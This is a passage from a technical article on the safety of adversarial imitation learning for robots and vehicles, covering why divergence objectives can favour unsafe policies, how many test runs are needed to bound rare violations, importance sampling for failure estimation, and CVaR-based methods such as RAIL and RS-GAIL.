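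GAIL's divergence lies between these two, and it can still favour a policy that often hits the tree. Suppose the learner must choose between always steering left and a mixed policy that hits the tree with probability $x$ and otherwise divides its runs evenly between left and right. Always steering left has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.43 from the expert, and the mixed policy has a lower one for every $x$ below 0.5. GAIL's objective would therefore rank a policy that crashes in 49% of runs above one that always steers left and never crashes. As with cloning, a policy that can represent both routes separately avoids the problem.

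Ke and colleagues computed the best policy exactly on two tiny tasks. Minimizing either the Jensen-Shannon or the expert-to-learner divergence produced an unsafe mixture of routes, while minimizing the learner-to-expert divergence produced a single safe route. In larger MuJoCo tests, the learner-to-expert method scored about the same as GAIL on three tasks and higher on three others, but both methods needed some of the true reward to train reliably. These tests measured reward rather than violations.

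### Why finite data blunt the infinite penalty

Safety seems to require an infinite penalty for leaving the expert's range of behaviour, but nobody knows the limits of that range. Forbidding everything outside the recordings has the same drawback as matching them exactly, and allowing for gaps in the recordings makes the penalty finite.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on how much of the penalty can be established from samples. If the learner's distribution is fully known but the expert's is known only through $N$ independent samples, no method that works for all distributions can establish with high confidence that the learner-to-expert divergence is larger than $\log N$. Their proof compares the real expert with an imaginary one who behaves like the learner with probability $1/N$ and like the real expert otherwise.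 The divergence from the learner to the imaginary expert is at most $\log N$. Yet with probability at least 1/4, all $N$ samples from the imaginary expert come from the real expert's behaviour, so they look just like samples from the real expert.

For rare violations, the remaining penalty is much less than $\log N$. Even if 40,000 recorded steps without a collision are generously treated as independent, they can't reliably rule out an expert who collides in one step in 40,000. Compared with that expert, a learner that collides in one step in 1,000 has a divergence of only about 0.0027, which is roughly four times GAIL's penalty and far from infinite. If the learner also collides in one step in 40,000, the penalty is zero, although it would still collide in about 2.5% of runs of 1,000 steps.

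In practice, the discriminator's smoothness also keeps AIRL's reward finite, even in states that no expert would enter. Ke and colleagues suggest replacing this part of the objective with outside knowledge. For example, a designer who knows that the expert avoids obstacles can add a separate penalty for hitting them, without having to estimate it from the absence of collisions in the expert's demonstrations.

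### Hazards that the demonstrations miss

Everything so far assumes that the demonstrations show what the expert does near a hazard. Suppose that in one run in 1,000 a person steps in front of the robot, and the expert brakes. The chance that 1,000 demonstrations include no such run is again $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. With 40 demonstrations it is 96%. It takes about 3,000 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of recording the situation at least once.

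Over 25,000 practice runs, the learner would encounter the person about 25 times, but this wouldn't show it how the expert would respond. It would brake in some of these runs and drive on in others, and the discriminator would have no example of the expert doing either to compare them with. The discriminator can distinguish the situation from the demonstrations, but the learner didn't cause the situation and can't avoid it.

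Even a perfect set of demonstrations would not make the problem easy to notice. If a person is in the way in one run out of 1,000, for five of that run's 1,000 steps, the situation accounts for five steps in a million. A learner that matches the expert everywhere else but hits the person every time could have a total variation distance from the expert of just 0.000005.

There is a further problem that follows from the form of the objective, whatever the algorithm. Let $s$ be a state that no demonstration visits, and let $w$ be the share of time that the learner spends there. The recorded frequency of every action in $s$ is zero. The contribution of $s$ to the Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore

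$$\sum_a w\,\pi(a\mid s)\log 2 = w\log 2,$$

whatever the learner does there. The total variation distance likewise depends only on $w$. The expert-to-learner divergence has no term for $s$, and the learner-to-expert divergence is infinite for every choice of action. The choice can affect the objective only through the states that follow.

The objective therefore scores a safe and an unsafe action equally if they lead to the same later states. Suppose the robot meets a sleeping cat, which none of the recordings contains. It can ease past or shove past, and either way it is on open floor one step later, so optimisation won't make it choose the gentler option. GAIL's entropy bonus, if switched on, would favour choosing each half the time.

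This is a deduction from the exact objective, not an experimental result. A real discriminator generalises between similar states, so it may well favour easing past if the expert slowed down around other soft objects, but it could also generalise the wrong way. In the earlier task with a pit, the later states show which action was wrong. Damage that leaves no trace in later states, including most harm to anything the state doesn't describe, gives no such signal.

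### Limiting the ratio of probabilities

A learner's probabilities can differ only slightly from the expert's while it still causes rare disasters much more often. A stronger requirement limits the ratio instead, so that for every event, the learner's probability is at most $C$ times the expert's. If the expert causes a collision in one run in a million and $C$ is 3, the learner does so in at most three runs in a million. If the expert's probability of a collision is zero, the learner's is also zero.

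The requirement is strict because small ratios multiply over a run. The environment responds to both in the same way, so its probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_E(\tau)}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Even if the learner is never more than 1% likelier than the expert to take any action, it can be about 21,000 times as likely to produce a particular sequence of 1,000 actions. A collision that happens in one in a million of the expert's runs could then happen in 2% of the learner's. If the limit is 0.1% per step, the learner is less than 2.8 times as likely as the expert to produce any such sequence.

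Limiting the learner-to-expert Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't ensure that violations that are rare for the expert stay rare for the learner, even if the limit covers whole runs. The divergence is the average, over the learner's runs, of the log of the ratio between the learner's and the expert's probabilities, and a few runs with an enormous ratio barely change that average. If the divergence is at most 1, an event with a probability of one in a million under the expert can still have a probability of 9.5% under the learner. Making the event 1,000 times rarer for the expert lowers that figure only to 5.9%.

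A ratio guarantee also needs a lower limit on how often the expert takes each action the learner might take, and recordings can't supply one for actions they don't contain. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) deals with this by letting the learner hand over to the expert when it is unsure. The method is Bayesian rather than adversarial. The learner starts with a list of possible models of the expert and updates their probabilities as it watches the expert act.

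1. It picks out the models it still takes seriously. A model stays in this set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all models at least as probable as itself, including its own.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the set gives to that action.
3. It acts with those lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability $\theta$ it asks the expert to choose.

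Suppose two models remain in the set when the learner is near a hazard. One gives probability 0.9 to turning left and 0.1 to turning right, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The learner turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks the expert with probability 0.3. If any model in the set gives zero probability to driving straight ahead, the learner never does so on its own.

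As long as the set contains the true model, the learner's own probability of choosing an action is at most the expert's. Including the times when the expert chooses, the action's total probability is at most $1+\theta$ times the expert's, where $\theta$ is the probability of querying the expert. The ratio of these two probabilities over a whole run therefore stays small if the query probabilities add up to a small number.

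Cohen and colleagues prove something weaker about the queries, namely that the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over the learner's entire life is at most

$$|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $w$ is the initial weight of the true model. Queries become rarer, but $\theta$ itself can still add up to an ever larger total. Their guarantee for rare events is correspondingly weaker than a constant ratio. As an event's probability under the expert approaches zero, its probability under the learner also approaches zero, but possibly much more slowly.

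The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The true expert must be on the list of models, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The environment must respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. And $\alpha$ must be well below $w$, because the true model may drop out of the set at some point with probability up to $\alpha/w$, and the guarantee no longer holds after that. But the method needs no resets, whereas the usual theory assumes that the learner can start again after a crash.

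The bounds are far too loose to be useful. With two actions, $w=0.001$ and $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the query bound is about $5\times10^{22}$, so a robot could query at every step for its whole life without reaching it. Over 1,000 steps, the limit on a bad event's probability falls below 100% only if its probability under the expert is less than about $e^{-3{,}600{,}000{,}000}$. The true model could also drop out with a probability of up to 0.1%. Lowering that probability limit to one in a million would multiply the query bound by a billion.

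In simulation, the learner did much better than the bounds suggest. The expert recommended restaurants to three demanding clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star. A client would quit once the recommendations clearly failed to follow the right pattern. The learner had to choose from about half a million models, only one of which was correct. In 20 trials of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per trial on average, and no client quit. On five of every eight steps, no client needed anything, so the learner asked for help about once for every 25 steps that required a decision.

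That result is encouraging for problems where the list of models is known and the expert has time to answer, though the learner is still only as safe as the expert. A robot taking 20 actions a second would need a human who could take over within a twentieth of a second, or a safe way to stop and wait.

### When another agent can choose the situation

A learner that perfectly matches the expert stays out of states the expert never enters, as long as all other agents behave as they did in the demonstrations. Those states may therefore seem harmless, but the learner can end up in them once another agent gains something by pushing the learner there.

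Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study what matching the experts' behaviour implies in games with several players. The experts play a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing only its own policy. For the learned policies, they measure the *Nash gap*, the most any one player could gain by such a change. With rewards between −1 and 1, the gap can't exceed $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 200 at $\gamma=0.99$.

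The gap can provably grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the fastest rate possible, even when the learned policies match the experts' occupancy measure exactly. In one example, a player can leave the usual path for a state that the experts never visit. The experts' response there would make the detour pointless, but no demonstration shows it. A learner that responds differently lets the player reach a high-reward state, and the player can repeat the detour in every run. The example adapts one from Tang (2024), *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, which showed that policies with the same value as the expert's can leave an arbitrarily large incentive to deviate.

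The theorem concerns rewards, but the same reasoning applies to a safety constraint. Suppose another robot saves time whenever it crowds ours into a corner that no demonstration includes. Matching the expert's behaviour doesn't determine what our robot does in that corner, so it may drive into a hazard. The other robot's behaviour determines how often ours ends up there, regardless of how rarely the expert would have.

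If the experts visit every state, an exact match on states and actions reproduces their policies and the gap is zero. Matching only the states doesn't guarantee a zero gap, even with full coverage. Bergerault and colleagues give an example with two cooperating players and three states in which the learned policies visit each state exactly as often as the experts do, yet the gap is at least 167 at $\gamma=0.99$.

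Real matches are approximate, which makes exploitability hard even to calculate. Finding the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even if the game is fully known. A usable guarantee does exist when every expert's policy is the best choice whatever the others do. With $n$ players and a cloning error of $\epsilon$, the gap is then at most

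$$\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For two players, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 40 out of a possible 200. Few interactions between robots or drivers are that simple, since the best moment to pull out usually depends on what the other driver does. For other games, Tang offers one algorithm that needs demonstrations that cover enough of the state space and another that needs an expert who can answer queries.

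## How many test runs reveal a rare violation

Closely matching the expert does not guarantee a low violation rate, so a developer has to measure the rate by running the trained policy. This is slow on a physical robot because someone has to reset the scene after every run. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of trials at 10 to 60 per setting. Robot tests of constrained imitation learning have used only 20 runs, and a study of heavy-tailed costs in GAIL used 50.

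### What a clean test proves

If a policy violates a constraint in a share $p$ of its runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small drug trials, where doctors often see no side effects because there are so few patients.

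| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A robot that hits something in one run out of eight could therefore plausibly pass a 20-run test. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. At one minute per run, that is about three weeks of continuous driving.

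The policy also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true violation rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of finishing 30,000 runs without a violation. For a 90% chance, the true rate has to be about 1 in 280,000. A developer could decide in advance to allow one violation, but the test then needs about 47,000 runs.

Comparing two policies takes even more runs. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of robot learning, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials per policy. The same calculation for violation rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000 gives about 235,000 trials per policy.

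Large tests are practical in simulation. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) ran each of its trained policies 10,000 times per test condition. The policies came from ordinary reinforcement learning rather than imitation, but the statistics are the same. One policy for a four-legged walker had no unsafe runs, but the upper limit on its rate of unsafe runs was still about 4.5 in 10,000. This is higher than $3/n$, even though the paper used only 90% confidence, because it tested nine conditions and required all nine limits to hold at once. It therefore divided the permitted 10% chance of error by nine, which replaces the 3 with 4.5. The paper also counted a run as unsafe only if its total cost exceeded 100, so the walker may still have violated constraints in runs that counted as safe.

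### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the robot makes 50 clean runs in ten sessions, and whether it skids into a hazard depends mostly on how slippery the floor is that day. The 50 runs give little more information than ten independent runs would, so the limit is about 26% instead of 6%. GS and colleagues avoid this by resetting their simulator to a fresh random state before each run, which is much harder to do with a real floor.

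The limit also applies only to the conditions in the test. On the robot's task of reaching goals among hazards, the best policy that GS and colleagues tested failed in 2.9% of runs. It failed in 3.0% when they added random errors to its actions, with a scale of 10% of the actions' range, and in 68% when they added errors of the same relative size to its sensor readings. These figures include runs in which the robot did not finish its task, so they are not violation rates. In another task, sensor noise raised one policy's task failures from 0 to 70% but lowered its share of unsafe runs from 19.5% to 14.6%, perhaps because a robot that makes little progress has fewer chances to hit things.

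It is easier to make the mistake of picking the best of several policies and ignoring the others when calculating its limit. Suppose a developer trains 50 candidates that all violate the constraint in 20% of runs, and tests each one 20 times. Each candidate has only a 1.2% chance of passing all 20 runs, but there is a 44% chance that at least one of the 50 will. Reporting an upper limit of 14% on that candidate's violation rate would be wrong. Dividing the 5% error probability by 50 gives a valid limit of 29%, but testing the chosen candidate again on fresh runs is usually better.

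Stopping rules can similarly undermine test results. A robot that violates the constraint in 20% of runs will produce 20 clean runs in a row after about 430 runs on average, so a developer who keeps testing until that happens has not shown that violations are rare.

Finally, test runs measure the violation rate of a single trained policy, so they don't show how reliably the training method produces safe ones. Training again with another random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training, gives another policy with its own violation rate. Even if five separately trained policies are all safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of seeds that give an unsafe policy is still 45%. GS and colleagues trained one policy per method and task, so the limits from their test runs do not apply to a retrained policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a 2026 review of work on robot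 hands, describes a benchmark that has hundreds of test sets but used only one training seed and one evaluation seed per method.

### Why the worst runs are hard to average

Checking a limit on CVaR, the average cost over the worst runs, takes even more data than checking a limit on the violation rate. With 50 runs, an estimate of CVaR over the worst tenth averages only five runs.

The ploughing policy from the earlier table has a cost of 8 in one run out of 100, so its true average over the worst tenth of runs is 0.8. In a test of 50 runs, there is a 61% chance that no bad run occurs, which gives an estimate of 0. If one bad run occurs, the estimate is 8 divided by 5, or 1.6. A 50-run test therefore cannot produce an estimate close to 0.8, and its most likely result makes the policy look perfectly safe. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is still 0.25, and reducing it to 0.08 takes about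 10,000 runs.

An upper limit must also account for costly events that didn't occur in any test run. If contact costs at most 1 per step and a run has 1,000 steps, 50 runs without contact are still consistent with a 5.8% chance of a run that costs 1,000. The worst tenth of runs could then average about 580. When costs have no known maximum, the data alone can't give a limit. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives limits for a quantile, such as the cost that only a tenth of runs exceed, without restricting the tail of the distribution. To limit the average beyond that quantile, it has to assume that the tail is not heavy, and a short test is likely to miss the runs that this assumption concerns.

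Ordinary averages have a milder version of this problem. For one policy tested over 10,000 runs with noisy actions, GS and colleagues report an average return of 26 and a guaranteed minimum average of −274. Their formula allows for returns anywhere in a range that works out at 20,000 points. This makes the guarantee useless, although the estimate of 26 is probably quite accurate.

### Making failures more frequent

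Most of those 30,000 runs are uninformative, because the robot drives across a dry floor and nothing happens. Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. If $P(x)$ is the normal probability of condition $x$ and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ has a violation}\}.$$

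Suppose a robot violates its constraint only on oily floors, in 10% of runs there, and one floor in 1,000 is oily. Its overall violation rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would contain an average of 0.1 violations. If half of the 1,000 test runs take place on oily floors instead, about 50 contain a violation. Each violation gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated rate is still 1 in 10,000. This estimate depends on the assumption that one floor in 1,000 is oily. If one in 100 is, the true rate is ten times higher, and more test runs of this kind would not reveal the error.

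Developers seldom know in advance which conditions are dangerous. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, searched for them automatically on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Californian highway, with one car under test and five others around it. The search used the cross-entropy method:

1. Simulate 5,000 drives, drawing the other cars' positions, speeds and driving styles from the current distribution.
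2. Pick out the most dangerous 1%, judged by how close the tested car came in time to a collision.
3. Shift the distribution towards the conditions in those drives, giving more weight to the ones that are likelier in normal traffic.
4. Repeat 100 times, then estimate the probability of a dangerous event from fresh drives with the correction above.

The search learned to box in the tested car and to speed up the cars behind it by 20%. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. For an event with a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000, the search's estimate had a standard error of 8.9 per million after 100,000 drives, compared with 14.1 per million for ordinary sampling.

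That gain is smaller than it looks, because the search alone used 500,000 drives, and ordinary sampling could have reached the same precision with at most about 250,000. The method did save drives in the main experiment, which tested a car that steered by camera. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had found and searched with 20,000 drives. A further 50,000 drives then gave a precision that ordinary sampling would have needed well over 150,000 to reach.

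The five other cars were themselves controlled by a set of models trained with GAIL, an adversarial imitation learning method, on recordings of real traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated probability is meaningful only if this traffic model is accurate. This is hard to achieve, because a GAIL driver can closely match ordinary driving and still cut in dangerously far too often or too rarely. The dangerous situations that the search finds are useful for debugging even if the traffic model is inaccurate.

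The method above fixes the traffic conditions before each drive begins. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) instead lets the disturbances depend on the state the system has reached, which suits failures that build up over many steps. On four test systems, this approach estimated failure probabilities more accurately than ordinary sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

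### Learning where a policy fails

The cross-entropy search needs a graded measure of danger to guide it. If runs are recorded only as "fell" or "did not fall" and falls are very rare, the search has nothing to guide it. To solve this problem, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used data from earlier in training, when the policy still failed often. They trained a network on these data to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training, then used its predictions to choose tests for the finished policy.

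To find a failure, the program draws many random starting conditions and runs the policy from the one that looks most dangerous. The tests used a simulated racing car, where any collision with a wall was a failure, and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The table shows medians over five policies.

| Task | Runs to find a failure, random | With the predictor | Runs to estimate the rate, random | With the predictor |
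|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The rate estimates cover a single policy per task and are within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 runs, so measuring its failure rate by random testing would have taken more runs than training it did.

Estimating the failure rate takes more care than finding one failure. The program accepts each random starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, then divides each failure's weight by the same square root. The square root makes the estimate as precise as possible if the predictions are correct. If they are wrong but never zero, the estimate is still right on average. But if the network predicts almost no chance of one type of failure, the program rarely tests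 the conditions that cause it, and an estimate from a limited number of runs will usually be too low.

Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. After 500,000 random test runs in total, 36 of the versions had never failed, which left no basis for choosing among them. Using the predictor, they chose a version that was more than three times as reliable. The last version was not the best, because reliability went up and down during training.

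The method assumes that early policies fail in ways related to the final policy's failures. This seems reasonable for an AIL learner, which often collides during training and so produces the necessary data as a by-product. The assumption is less likely to hold for a failure that appears only once the policy is good, such as taking corners at a speed the early versions never reached. The method also needs the right distribution of starting conditions. If a search finds nothing, the $3/n$ rule does not apply, because the runs were not a random sample of normal use.

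### Recent work on testing robot policies

Research on evaluating learned robot policies has grown since 2025, mostly to make better use of a few dozen real trials. Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test for comparing two imitation-learned policies, which lets the tester check the results after every trial and stop early. With a conventional test, adding trials after an inconclusive result invalidates the stated confidence. The new test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to graded scores and reports savings of up to 70% over tests with a fixed number of trials. Graded scores could also help with safety, since the closest approach to a hazard is informative even in a run without contact. Estimating a collision rate from near misses again requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution.

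Adding simulated trials can also reduce the number of real trials needed. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm on 60 real objects, simulated the same 60 cases, and simulated up to 700 more. They corrected the average simulated score by the average difference between real and simulated scores in the 60 pairs. The resulting interval for the arm's average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone, which reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. There was no reduction in a setting where simulated and real scores were uncorrelated.

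The method works even with an inaccurate simulator, as long as the test cases are drawn at random from the conditions of interest. But it is little help with rare violations. If the real robot has an accident in one run out of 1,000 and the simulator never reproduces it, there is a 94% chance that none of the 60 real trials will include one, and the correction will then leave such accidents out.

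Other recent methods look for failures without estimating how common they are. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to the shapes of objects until a policy that handled the originals fails badly. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates simulated tests on the boundary between success and failure as friction, mass and other properties vary. The share of failures in such tests is not a violation rate, because these methods oversample difficult conditions.

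Some developers now test policies inside a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action. These models learn from recordings, and driving recordings contain very few crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the model then learns only how dangerous situations end when everyone survives. A reckless policy can therefore look as safe as a careful one, however many runs the test includes. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video world model towards pessimistic predictions. The steered model also predicts failure for some recorded robot runs that succeeded. Many of those runs did look risky, so the warnings help developers decide what to test on the real robot, but counting them would not give the policy's violation rate.

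## Heavy-tailed costs and training to reduce them

Few studies of adversarial imitation learning measure the worst runs. The best-known measurements are from *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017), which compared GAIL policies with the experts they imitated. On most tasks, GAIL's worst runs were much worse than the expert's. Santara and colleagues then added a term to GAIL's objective that penalises the worst runs, and called the resulting method RAIL, for risk-averse imitation learning.

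### What the 2017 experiments measured

The comparison used five MuJoCo tasks and kept GAIL's original setup, including the same trained networks as experts and the largest sets of demonstrations from the 2016 tests. The cost of a run is the negative of its total score under the task's true reward, which is not available to the learner. A robot that scores 3,000 has a cost of −3,000, and lower costs are better.

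Santara and colleagues plotted the costs of 250 runs. On Hopper and Humanoid, GAIL had more runs with very high costs than the expert did, which they describe as a heavier tail. They then summarised the tail with two numbers, each estimated from 50 runs. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the cost that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost within that worst tenth.

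| Task | VaR, expert | VaR, GAIL | VaR, RAIL | CVaR, expert | CVaR, GAIL | CVaR, RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5.9 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −3,755 | −1,758 | −3,746 | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,432 | −2,688 | −3,150 | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −5,403 | −5,314 | −5,404 | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −9,840 | −2,641 | −9,252 | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

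GAIL's worst tenth scores about half as much as the expert's on Hopper and less than a third as much on Humanoid, but on Walker it scores about 1,000 points more. On Reacher, GAIL's CVaR is twice the expert's even though the histogram shows no heavy tail. A high CVaR can simply mean that a policy is worse or more variable overall. For costs that follow a bell curve, for example, the CVaR of the worst tenth is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations.

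The VaR columns also show that about a tenth of GAIL's Humanoid runs failed this way, scoring 2,641 or less, while nine out of ten expert runs scored at least 9,840. A 50-run test would miss failures this frequent only about once in 200 attempts. The experiment therefore provides evidence about failures that happen in one run out of ten, but hardly any about those that happen in one out of 10,000.

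### Making the worst runs trainable

Training against CVaR looks awkward, because the definition refers to the worst tenth of runs, and which runs those are changes whenever the policy does. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, from research on financial risk, avoids the problem. For a cost $Z$ and a tail share $q$, here 0.1,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z)=\min_{\nu}\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big).$$

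The extra number $\nu$ is a threshold. Raising it slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times the share of runs above $\nu$, divided by $q$. The two effects cancel when exactly a share $q$ of runs lies above $\nu$, so the best threshold is the VaR. The expression then equals the VaR plus the average excess over it in the worst tenth of runs.

The ploughing policy from the earlier examples has a cost of 8 in one run out of 100 and 0 otherwise. The expression is $0.08/0.1=0.8$ with $\nu=0$, 1.7 with $\nu=1$, and 9.8 with $\nu=-1$. The minimum, 0.8, is the CVaR given earlier. The usual verbal definition of CVaR, the average cost of runs at or above the VaR, would give the wrong value here. The VaR is 0 and every run has a cost of at least 0, so the average would include all runs and be only 0.08.

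The expression contains only an ordinary average and one adjustable number, so gradient descent can reduce it along with everything else.

### The added loss term

RAIL applies this formula to the discriminator's costs. Let $Z_D$ be a run's total discounted cost according to the discriminator. The objective is GAIL's plus one term:

$$\min_{\pi,\nu}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)]-H(\pi)+\lambda_{\mathrm{CVaR}}\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(Z_D-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big).$$

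Each training round then differs from GAIL's in three ways.

1. The discriminator gives extra weight to the learner's most expensive runs. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{CVaR}}=0.5$ and GAIL's cost $\log D$, a step in one of the worst tenth of runs counts six times as much as a step in any other run.
2. The policy step makes runs above the threshold less likely, in proportion to how far they exceed it. Runs below the threshold have no effect on the new term.
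3. The threshold moves up if more than a tenth of the runs exceed it, and down if fewer do.

CVaR improved from −1,348 to −3,728 on Hopper and from −1,299 to −4,640 on Humanoid, both better than the expert. RAIL beat GAIL on both tail measures on all five tasks, and its average cost fell about as quickly during training. In a two-page version of the paper, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2018) add that RAIL lowered tail risk without reducing average performance.

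The comparison gives RAIL some advantage because Santara and colleagues chose $\lambda_{\mathrm{CVaR}}$ separately for each task after a coarse search, with values from 0.25 to 0.75, while they left GAIL at its original settings.

### What the term reduces

The learner has no access to the true cost, so the new term reduces the tail of the discriminator's cost, which measures how unlike the expert a run looks. As in the earlier comparison of divergences, a step that looks nothing like the expert's has a cost 0.69 higher than an ordinary one, regardless of the harm it does. Before discounting, ten steps of harmless dithering therefore add ten times as much to a run's cost as one step of collision, and the worst tenth of runs could consist entirely of dithering.

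Short runs also tend to land in the worst tenth, however expert-like they were, because each additional step lowers a run's total cost. This helps on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, where a run ends early because the robot has fallen, and it may explain part of RAIL's success there. If runs ended at a goal instead, the same term would penalise the quickest successes. Santara and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the objective. RAIL would probably also need DAC's correction for the end of a run.

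Scarce tail data are another weakness. The original GAIL setup collects 50,000 steps per round, or about 50 runs of 1,000 steps, so only around five runs inform the new term. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the general rule that the effective sample size for a CVaR constraint is the tail share multiplied by the number of runs. Getting five runs from the worst thousandth would therefore take 5,000 runs per round. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still treats this inefficiency as a major obstacle in ordinary reinforcement learning. Because CVaR is an average of quantiles in the tail, the method adds a term for those quantiles, which lets every run contribute to training. The paper reports much better sample efficiency.

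Each CVaR figure in the test results also depends on only five of the 50 test runs, too few to be reliable. If one of the five Hopper runs had been an immediate fall instead of a normal run worth 3,750 points, the figure would have changed by 750. The paper gives no error ranges for the tail measures.

Even a reliable figure would measure task cost, not safety. A fall is a plausible stand-in for a violation, but a high-cost run on Reacher is one where the arm reaches its target slowly or inaccurately. A robot could also complete its task quickly by driving through a hazard, and that run would have a low cost.

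### Does GAIL really have a bad tail?

A year later, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) used the same GAIL code in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* and did not find the poor tail performance that Santara and colleagues had reported. They were not surprised, because the standard MuJoCo tasks are deterministic and only the policy's randomness makes runs differ.

The original GAIL results from 2016 also fit poorly with the 2017 figures. The Hopper policy trained on 25 demonstrations averaged 3,561 points over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 3, so no run can have scored below about 3,539. In 2017, the worst tenth of runs averaged 1,348. The Humanoid policy trained on 240 demonstrations averaged 10,362 with a standard deviation of 61, so none of its 50 runs can have scored below about 9,930. The worst tenth in 2017 averaged 1,299.

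Neither group necessarily made a mistake. Each 2016 figure on these tasks comes from a single trained policy, and some of that paper's other policies, such as one for Walker, were erratic. Most likely, GAIL sometimes produces a policy that often falls and sometimes a steady one, depending on the random seed and settings. If so, a bad tail is a property of a particular trained policy, and comparing one GAIL policy with one RAIL policy can't show how much of the improvement comes from the new term.

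Lacotte and colleagues also found an apparent error in RAIL's published derivation. Changing the discriminator changes the cost of each step in a run by a different amount, and the correct gradient adds up these changes. The published derivation instead multiplies by a single number, the sum of the discount factors. Lacotte and colleagues corrected this in their own version of RAIL, so their experiments test the idea more than the original implementation.

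### Matching the expert's risk

Their own method, risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL), instead trains the learner to minimise its average cost while keeping its CVaR no higher than the expert's.

Ordinary matching does not ensure this. Suppose the robot can drive in a lane near the hazards or in one further away, and each step in the near lane costs 1. The expert spends a tenth of its time in the near lane, in visits of about ten steps. The learner picks a lane at the start of each run, the near one with probability 0.1, and stays in it. Over 1,000 steps, both have an average cost of 100. They differ only in how often they change lanes, so the total variation distance between their occupancy measures is about 0.02. But each run in the learner's worst tenth costs 1,000, while the expert's worst tenth averages less than 200.

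Lacotte and colleagues prove more generally that if two occupancy measures are a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ apart, the worst-case difference in CVaR is at least $\delta/q$. For the worst tenth of runs ($q = 0.1$), this difference can be ten times the distance the learner was trained to reduce.

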